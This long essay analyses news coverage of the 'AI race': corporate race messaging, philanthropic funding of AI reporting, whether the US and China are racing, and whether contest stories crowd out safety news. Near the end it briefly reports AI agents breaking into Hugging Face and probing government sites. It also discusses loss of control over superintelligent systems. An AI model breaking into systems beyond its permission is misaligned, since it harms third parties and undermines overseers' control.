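### Ready-made race language

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, the AI company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code linking to a five-point plan. Transformer gives many other examples, including OpenAI's submission to the government's AI Action Plan, a national strategy published later that year. The submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race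 with China. Companies and investors have also used this language to oppose particular bills.

AI labs' warnings about China predate ChatGPT. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that the leading labs moved over about two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China. She thinks appeals to rivalry are almost the only way to win bipartisan support for government spending. But she doesn't think the warnings are all cynical, because Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei seem to her to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate. She agrees that rivals shouldn't get ahead.

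Companies and their allies have certainly supplied race language, but that does not show that reporters adopted it. Advertisements and opinion pieces, such as the one Altman wrote for The Washington Post in 2024, appear in newspapers without any reporter having to agree with them.

News outlets have clearly adopted the messaging in at least one case, Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment", which reached headlines within days. There is also evidence against adoption. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, but in CSET's count the competition frame's share of AI articles had already peaked in 2015, and it did not climb back as the messaging grew. But that count stopped in 2020, before the biggest campaigns. Reporters can also cover the messaging itself as news. One New York Times article in the Tech Policy Press sample described technology leaders as capitalising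 on "anti-China fervor in Washington".

### Who pays for AI reporting

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and manages much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The reporter who wrote Transformer's article on race language held a post at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Transformer discloses both ties in the article.

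The Tarbell Center trains journalists for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine, according to its *Fellowship* page. Hosts have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Manifund's grants database, records about $26 million in donations since 2022, 89% from Coefficient Giving. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell pledged in October 2026 to give $10 million in grants by the end of 2027.

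The main dispute began in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the groups in it, the Future of Life Institute, donates to Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about its content. NBC then added a disclosure.

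The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader complaint. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. It also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so donors were paying for one reporter while the newsroom was losing others. But the newspaper did not compare the fellows' articles with those of other reporters, and its examples include deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which AI reporters without a fellowship also cover.

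Tarbell replies that neither it nor its donors direct coverage. It says editors at the host newsrooms have full control, and people at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani the same. Tani noted that fellows had written positive stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Even so, he thought editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

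The reply is convincing on whether donors dictate stories, but less so on whether their money changes the mix of stories. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a partisan newsletter article, objects that a small network of donors controls the funds. Donors can influence coverage by choosing which reporters to support, even if they never edit a story. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but it has also described its ideal applicants as people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. In its fundraising, it says it wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands those risks. Whether that would correct the coverage or distort it depends on how much attention the risks deserve.

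Technology companies have paid for journalism too. The Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting, describes company-backed grants and training programmes, often concentrated where the companies faced the most pressure from regulators. These programmes made publishers more dependent on the industry they covered.

Donors worried about AI risk don't always fund safety stories. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy also funded two think tanks, CSET and RAND, and that both appear to have influenced the Biden administration's strategy of containing China. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell's first institutional grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast that NPR distributes. NPR was to receive a separate $250,000. In an analysis, NPR (2026) describes the show as covering "the drama and intrigue surrounding AI companies",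 which sounds closer to the commercial contest. NPR sells the sponsorships, and its executives are delighted by the prospect of new sponsors and listeners.

### What reporters could do differently

Journalists and researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them changes how newsrooms frame a release.

The best-known guide is a list of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism that the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published in 2022. The pitfalls include repeating a company's promotional terms, treating its spokespeople as neutral, and reporting performance figures without caveats. An editor could check a launch story against the list in minutes, and would have caught the misleading comparison of GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores by doing so. But the list mainly guards against hype. An accurate article about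 OpenAI overtaking Anthropic could avoid all 18 pitfalls and still present the release as a contest. Porto's suggested questions, such as who benefits from a product and what the trade-offs are, would do more to change the frame.

Newsrooms could also run their own tests, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) recommends. This is the only proposal with results to show. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it emphasised the model's improved visual reasoning. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found the model slightly better at working out where, when and by whom a photograph was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at identifying a photograph's location. Both results gave reporters independent evidence about OpenAI's claim. But these tests measured usefulness, and few newsrooms could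 safely test whether a model helps someone attack a power grid. Newsroom benchmarks could also give reporters another ranking to cover as a contest.

The Reuters Institute researchers want reporters to rely less on companies and find a wider range of independent academics. One British outlet had begun tracking the gender of its sources to counter unconscious bias, and it could track their employers in the same way. García-García and colleagues found that source diversity differed between countries mainly because some newsrooms published multi-source stories more often. That suggests newsrooms could add at least one independent source to each launch story, preferably someone who has used the model. This would work better if companies gave evaluators more time, but the researchers Huo interviewed for NPR said evaluations don't predict a model's behaviour very well.

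Tarbell's fellowships are an attempt to fix the shortage of specialists, and someone could compare the fellows' launch stories with those of their colleagues. For Chinese AI, the obvious remedy is to hire more reporters who read Chinese, and Zhou's work from abroad shows that they don't have to be based in China.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it applies equally to company money and philanthropy. NBC added its note about Tarbell's donors only after OpenAI complained.

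## Is there a race, and does calling it one make it worse?

"AI race" can mean at least four things: that companies compete for customers, that the United States and China compete in AI, that both governments are racing to build AGI, or that whoever builds it first will permanently dominate everyone else. The evidence for the first two is strong. The third is doubtful, especially for China, and the fourth is a prediction about technology that nobody has built. A news story that describes a race misleads readers when it gives evidence for one of the first two claims but leaves them believing the third or fourth.

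### Companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted years before ChatGPT that AI companies compete for staff as well as customers.

The better objection is that the word "race" implies a finish line and a single winner. Several companies can make money from AI indefinitely, as several do from cars. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, prefers to describe AI as one part of a global digital economy, subject to the same market constraints as any other industry.

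AGI would be a finish line of sorts, though, and the leading American companies say they are trying to reach it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article for The Wire China, that the race to AGI is between American companies.

### Countries

People who believe China and America are competing can point to what both governments say and do. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its plan, which the Lowy Institute quotes, connects AI with national defence, "comprehensive national power" and competitiveness. America imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

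Chinese companies are also close behind. In the summer of 2026 Zhipu's GLM 5.2 briefly led the Artificial Analysis index among models with published weights, and its low price attracted business customers. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest model with published weights. But GLM's ranking excludes closed models such as Claude, so it doesn't measure how far Chinese labs trail the best American ones. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives from Anthropic and OpenAI warned Washington privately that Chinese firms were catching up by "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' answers. If the executives are right, distillation would help explain why the lag is short, but it would be much less useful to a Chinese company that wanted to take the lead.

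The evidence against there being a race is mostly economic. Semiconductors are the third most traded product in the world, after oil and cars, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. Customers choose from both American and Chinese models. The Internet Governance Project concludes that there isn't really a national competition, because the costs and benefits don't follow national borders. That conclusion goes too far, because countries can trade heavily and still compete, and the chip controls are hard to explain except as competition.

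It is less clear what the countries are competing at. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. But David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips to China serves that goal. China was already ahead in early 2025 by other measures, including robot installations, smart cities and the use of generative AI in business, according to Huw Roberts in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* A reporter who relied on robot installations would name a different leader from one who relied on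 model benchmarks.

### Governments and AGI

The case that there is a race to AGI is strongest on the American side. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials had told its reporters privately that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI. On the Chinese side, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the government's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop it. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI.

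A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, according to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and China's plans don't read like an attempt to win one. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it focuses on getting industries to use the technology, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state AGI programme. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

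American AI companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Those two figures don't represent national totals, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and robots.

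Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, because Chinese labs might spend more on AGI if they could buy the hardware. DeepSeek's founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. Public plans also can't rule out a secret programme. The evidence comes from fewer people than it seems to, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both The Wire China's article and the research behind Transformer's, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for the conclusion that people linked to America invented most of the story. Chan and Roberts provide some independent support, as does Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who told Transformer that the Party is mainly interested in what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

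Even the American half of the claim is uncertain. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An administration with advisers who hold that view isn't obviously trying to build AGI first, though Trump has also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race has begun, though they report that most leaders of the top AI companies advocate racing.

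### Is it an arms race?

The phrase "arms race" also implies that AI is a weapon. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. She reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A Chinese hospital that installs a better diagnostic model doesn't make Americans less safe, whereas a new Chinese missile might.

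Scholars accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many such races among countries and some violent groups, rather than one big contest between America and China. The term "arms race" may therefore suit a story about targeting software, but it rarely suits one about a chatbot.

The line between civilian and military AI is blurry, however. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and it turned out to be very good at breaking into computers. Rivalry over a technology can also be dangerous even if the technology isn't a weapon.

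### The first to arrive

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The modern version of this argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose two countries are six months apart when the leader's systems become good enough to do research by themselves. Those systems design better ones, which do the same in turn, and the gap widens before the follower reaches the same point. The leader might then be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines, or build a missile defence that could stop every missile, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. Rendall and colleagues think the first stage may already have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

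Sceptics dispute the later stages. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. New inventions also take time to procure and produce. Others expect spies to close the gap. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, where Soviet agents got past some of the tightest security of the war. According to Hatz, Ord concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate and leave rival teams close behind.

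Rendall and colleagues also argue that the winner might not be a country. If nobody has found out how to make a superintelligent system do what its developers intend, the first country to build one could lose control of it, and racing would leave less time to learn how.

American labs have not turned their lead over Chinese labs into a large one, which is some evidence against lasting dominance. People who expect such dominance can reply that past AI systems didn't do most of their own research. Neither side can test its view yet, so a reporter who presents a launch as a step towards permanent dominance is reporting a forecast.

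### Could the story make itself true?

Belief in a race could start one even if the belief is false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), introducing a collection of essays on the subject, puts more weight on this danger than on whether the framing is accurate. Put together, the argument has four steps:

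1. People in one country come to believe that a rival is racing them.
2. They become more afraid of losing than of an accident.
3. They spend less on safety, or drop rules that would slow them down.
4. The rival notices and speeds up, which makes the original belief true.

There is good evidence for the first step in Washington. Sheehan and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar write that "who's winning" is one of the questions officials there ask them most often. News coverage may have contributed to the belief that there is a race, but companies also promote that belief directly to officials.

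The evidence for the second step is more mixed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American officials went from worrying about AI misuse in general to worrying that China would reach AGI first, which led to the chip controls of 2022. This suggests that fear of losing shaped policy, but not that officials feared losing more than an accident. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think future officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

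The third step matters most and has the least direct evidence. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. In the same model, safety work can increase the risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. But these results depend on the model's assumptions. Nobody seems to have compared safety budgets before and after a company or government came to believe there was a race. There is also at least one example of the opposite. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI, despite the competition, paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

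For the fourth step, the research firm Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation push each other further. An anecdote about safety also matches what the theory predicts. America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", came out in July 2025, around the time of an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. But this is a single remark, which an American researcher at the meeting passed on to Transformer.

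The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China isn't racing. Americans have talked about a race since 2017 and restricted China's access to chips since 2022, so if race talk made rivals race, there should be signs of it by now. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe China setting up a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025 and proposing a plan for global AI governance that summer. The effect may be slow or weak. The line about general AI in the new Five-Year Plan could be an early sign of the effect, or it could be unrelated to America.

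### Leaving competition out

Critics of race talk can also go too far, since if competition makes companies careless, a reporter who leaves it out can't explain why safeguards weaken. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the race as a source of danger separate from the technology, because competition pushes companies and countries into choices that leave everyone worse off.

Axios' headline calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each slow down to do more testing or carry on. If both slow down, both are safer and neither loses ground. But whatever one company does, the other gains customers by carrying on, so both carry on, even though each would prefer that both slow down. A reporter who covered only one company would probably conclude that its managers were reckless. Covering the rivalry would let the reporter explain why more careful managers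 might do the same, and why a remedy would have to bind both companies.

This is a good reason to report competition as the cause of a safety problem, but a weak one for reporting who is ahead on a coding benchmark. It applies better to companies than to governments, because a reporter who blames weak safeguards on a Chinese sprint towards AGI may be citing a cause that doesn't exist.

### Asking for a slowdown while trying to win

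On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that combines the competition and safety frames. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,324. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. According to the Internet Governance Project, it also recognises that competition discourages companies from slowing down. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

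Zvi's newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* calls the letter the most important in years and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Sam Altman had been moving toward the same position since the Hugging Face break-in, and said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

A day before the letter, Anthropic published its position on open-weight models (Willison, 2026). In it, Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than America's and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises an essay he wrote months earlier, in January 2026, which said that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

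The Internet Governance Project finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance" than Anthropic's. It argues that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of theft.

The charge is too broad as a criticism of the letter, because the signatories are individuals from several companies who don't necessarily share Anthropic's views on chips. Someone can also want both a lead and an agreement. Aschenbrenner argued that America could "cash in" part of its lead to spend longer on safety, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

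How far the two aims conflict also depends on what a slowdown involves. Without help from China, American companies could let outside evaluators work inside them and at least begin to coordinate their pace with one another. The conflict the Internet Governance Project describes arises mainly when the slowdown has to be global.

After the Second World War, America proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. This history suggests that if America's chip controls kept China well behind, China would have a similar reason to refuse a slowdown that would leave it in second place.

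## Which stories get less room?

Contest stories could also do harm by crowding out other stories, taking space, time or interest away from them. Researchers have shown that this happens in television news. Several AI safety stories seem to have received little coverage, but there is no good evidence that contest stories displaced them.

### What crowding out requires

Suppose a government publishes a report on AI risk in the week of a major model launch, and few newspapers mention it. To say that the launch crowded the report out, someone has to show that newspapers would have covered the report in an ordinary week. They also have to show that the launch used up space, reporters' time or readers' interest that the report needed, and that the launch caused the lack of coverage, rather than another event or the report being dull.

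The best test of this kind is Eisensee and Strömberg's 2007 paper *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, which studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered about 10% of them, and the U.S. government's disaster office sent relief to about 20%. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student near Atlanta shot six classmates, a month after the Columbine school massacre. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks covered a similar storm, and its victims did get relief.

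Two storms are too few to show a pattern, so Eisensee and Strömberg measured how busy the news was after every disaster. They did this by checking whether the Olympics were on and counting the minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, those stories filled 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme. The Olympics don't affect how severe a foreign flood is, and the disasters in busy periods were about as severe as the rest. So if disasters got less coverage when the news was busy, the other news was probably the reason.

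When the top three stories took 2.4 minutes longer, a large difference by the study's measure, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, these chances fell by about 5 and 6 points respectively. These are big effects, since only one disaster in ten made the news.

But the study also found much larger differences unrelated to crowding out. To have the same chance of coverage, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Some AI safety stories may, like droughts, get little coverage even when there is little other news.

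### When one issue helps another

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain only if another loses. An evening broadcast had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times for about eight. Websites have no such limit, but Zhu's argument rests mainly on the audience's limited attention. More outlets don't give people more time, and even people who can name as many important issues as they like name only four or five on average.

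With two competing issues, his model is:

change in concern about an issue = b × (its coverage × concern about the rival) − c × (the rival's coverage × concern about the issue)

The first part represents people who switch from the rival issue because of the coverage, and the second represents people who switch to the rival issue. The numbers b and c measure the strength of each effect, and the values for coverage and concern come from the previous week.

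Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls from 1990 and 1991, using the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. News about the deficit made people worry less about the war, and vice versa. But news about either issue made people worry more about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about how the war and the deficit would affect the economy.

Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. His test also measured what the public worried about, so it doesn't show that war stories took space from deficit stories.

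Later work mostly supports him. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, found that some topics displaced others in tweets, blogs and online news after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. CityU CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022) summarises a study of 60 years of American public opinion, which found that competition between issues was more common than cooperation or coexistence. Zhu co-wrote that study and directs the centre that published the summary, so the study isn't independent support.

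Still, the recession is an important exception. Eisensee and Strömberg found something similar. A disaster was about 7% more likely to make the news if the networks had covered the same type of disaster on another continent in the previous three days. So a big story can take attention from unrelated stories while drawing attention to related ones. A model launch and a safety report are related, so the launch could draw attention to the report or take attention from it.

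### Two days after the DeepSeek crash

The first International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, two days after the success of DeepSeek-R1 sent Nvidia's shares plunging. A UK government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, called it the first comprehensive, shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with 100 experts nominated by 30 countries, including China and the United States, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report was modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel.

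This is probably the best candidate for crowding out, because the competing story, DeepSeek, was very large and came at nearly the same time. DeepSeek appeared in 19% of the AI coverage that CARMA analysed for the whole of 2025, second only to ChatGPT at 36%.

There is no published count of how many outlets covered the International AI Safety Report. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* covered it and also discussed how little R1 cost to run. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #47* gave the report one line in a list of links, and explained elsewhere that people could misuse open models such as R1 without being traced. A safety organisation has no commercial reason to prefer a story about a race, so the newsletter's editors may have thought that their readers already knew what was in the report, or that a review of existing research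 wasn't news.

The press release may also have contributed. Its headline presented the report as preparation for a summit in Paris the following month, which gave reporters a reason to wait. A second round of stories, which included DeepSeek, appeared just before the summit. *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) opened with an arms race triggered by panic over DeepSeek and introduced Bengio as the report's author. Two days later, Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) put the safety warning in the headline and a "frantic race by tech giants" in the first sentence. It quoted Bengio as saying that DeepSeek had sped up the race, "which isn't good for safety".

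So DeepSeek may have drawn attention away from the report in the week it came out and toward it a week later, as the Gulf War drew attention to the recession. But the Free Malaysia Today article consists largely of remarks by Bengio, the report's chairman, including his fear that humanity could disappear within ten years, and it includes little of what the 100 experts concluded.

DeepSeek's launch also prompted safety stories. Without it, Semafor would not have run *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future*, which noted that the app sent users' data to China but focused on what might happen when people ran the downloaded model themselves and gave it more access.

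Eisensee and Strömberg could use the Olympics because the Games have no bearing on floods. DeepSeek's success did affect how important a report on AI risk seemed, so it can't serve the same purpose. A better test would compare many AI safety reports, some released during big unrelated news, such as an election or a war, and others in quiet weeks. This would show whether other news easily displaces safety reports, though not whether contest stories do.

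### System cards that came late or not at all

A missing system card is harder to cover than a published report because no event prompts a story. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on both gaps at the time, but nobody has published a count of the coverage.

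Chinese developers gave reporters even less safety information. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported, citing an unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks. Unlike American companies, Chinese ones didn't announce the results of their tests.

When a company had not published safety test results by launch, reporters could not describe them, so stories about competition did not crowd them out. Reporters could still have written that the results were missing. A busy launch day might explain why few did, but that is a guess.

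Publishing a model card late may have much the same effect as crowding out. If the card appears three weeks after the launch, most reporters have moved on to another model and will return only if the results are alarming. Better-resourced newsrooms would only partly solve this problem, because companies decide when to publish the card.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for handling dangerous models. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

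Some outlets treated Anthropic's policy change as a serious safety story. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Two headlines don't show how widely the news spread, and CARMA's published figures don't separate this story from other news about Anthropic.

Even if the coverage was thin, competition between AI companies is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic changed the rule because of competition, so a reporter who explained the decision had to mention it. The Winter Olympics had also ended two days before.

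A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was getting less attention to begin with. In 2025 it received 4% of the coverage of AI companies in CARMA's sample, compared with 22% for OpenAI. But the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks after the policy change, got a great deal of coverage. The revised policy gave reporters much less to write about than Mythos did, although it arguably mattered more to how the company would handle later models.

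### Which risks the news covers

Two studies by the same team show which AI dangers reporters write about. Both use English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and cover AI news in general rather than releases specifically.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a sample of 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the effects and sorted them into categories.

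| Risk category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, political manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control, human extinction |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

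The shares add up to 115% because one article can cover several risks. A story about lost jobs can also cover extinction, so the table doesn't show categories competing for a fixed amount of space. The small share for existential risk also doesn't settle whether headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, because it measures coverage rather than its effect on readers.

Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones, while environmental risk appeared in 0.7% on the right and 2.4% on the left. Outlets that the rating service the researchers used judged least biased covered nearly every kind of risk less often than those at either end of the political spectrum.

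The table leaves out some of the risks that matter most at a frontier release. The researchers dropped six of the study's twelve categories because GPT-4o did poorly on them. One was system and operational risks, which included safety and performance failures. Even with the categories combined into broad groups, GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against human coding, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used seven different categories, and its sorting was more reliable, scoring 0.90. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category overall, ranging from 25.1% of Israeli articles to 44.6% of South African ones. Misuse by malicious people ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

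Failures and limits of AI systems appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones, the two highest shares. This category is closer to the safety frame than anything in the larger study, but it includes both extinction and everyday weaknesses, such as guardrails that users can easily break. In America, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction and left-wing outlets about everyday weaknesses.

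American outlets also differed by politics in how often they covered other risks:

| Risk category | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The figures don't rise or fall steadily from left to right, since centre-right outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms more than any other group did, in 40.2% of their articles. The labels can also mislead, as the 43.1% figure for "misuse" is far above the share of articles about hackers or weapons. Much of the "misuse" coverage in right-wing outlets concerned attempts to make AI "woke", while left-wing outlets wrote about far-right propaganda. Very few of the left-wing articles mentioned the possibility that AI could advise terrorists on biological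 weapons.

Paywalls and dead links prevented the team from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted for the larger study and more than four-fifths for the smaller one. The results therefore represent free news better than they represent newspapers that charge for access.

Neither study tested whether some stories crowd out others. Both show that some risks get little coverage, which could have many causes. Reporters often lack data on environmental harm, for example. In *The AI stories we tell*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, one speaker says that AI's carbon emissions and water use are poorly understood and urges newsrooms to press companies to disclose them. In the same article, investigative reporter Niamh McIntyre describes structural barriers to holding private AI companies to account, and more space in the newspaper wouldn't remove them.

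### After something goes wrong

The summer of 2026 is the best evidence that safety stories can lead the news even during intense competition. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the breach made headlines for months, including Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" in August and "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach" in September.

OpenAI's pauses in training also made news. In August the company announced that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a broader pause in September, and the Associated Press's headline began "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites". Soon afterwards Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. None of these headlines mentions a rival. News agencies supply stories to other outlets, which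 can repeat their headlines widely.

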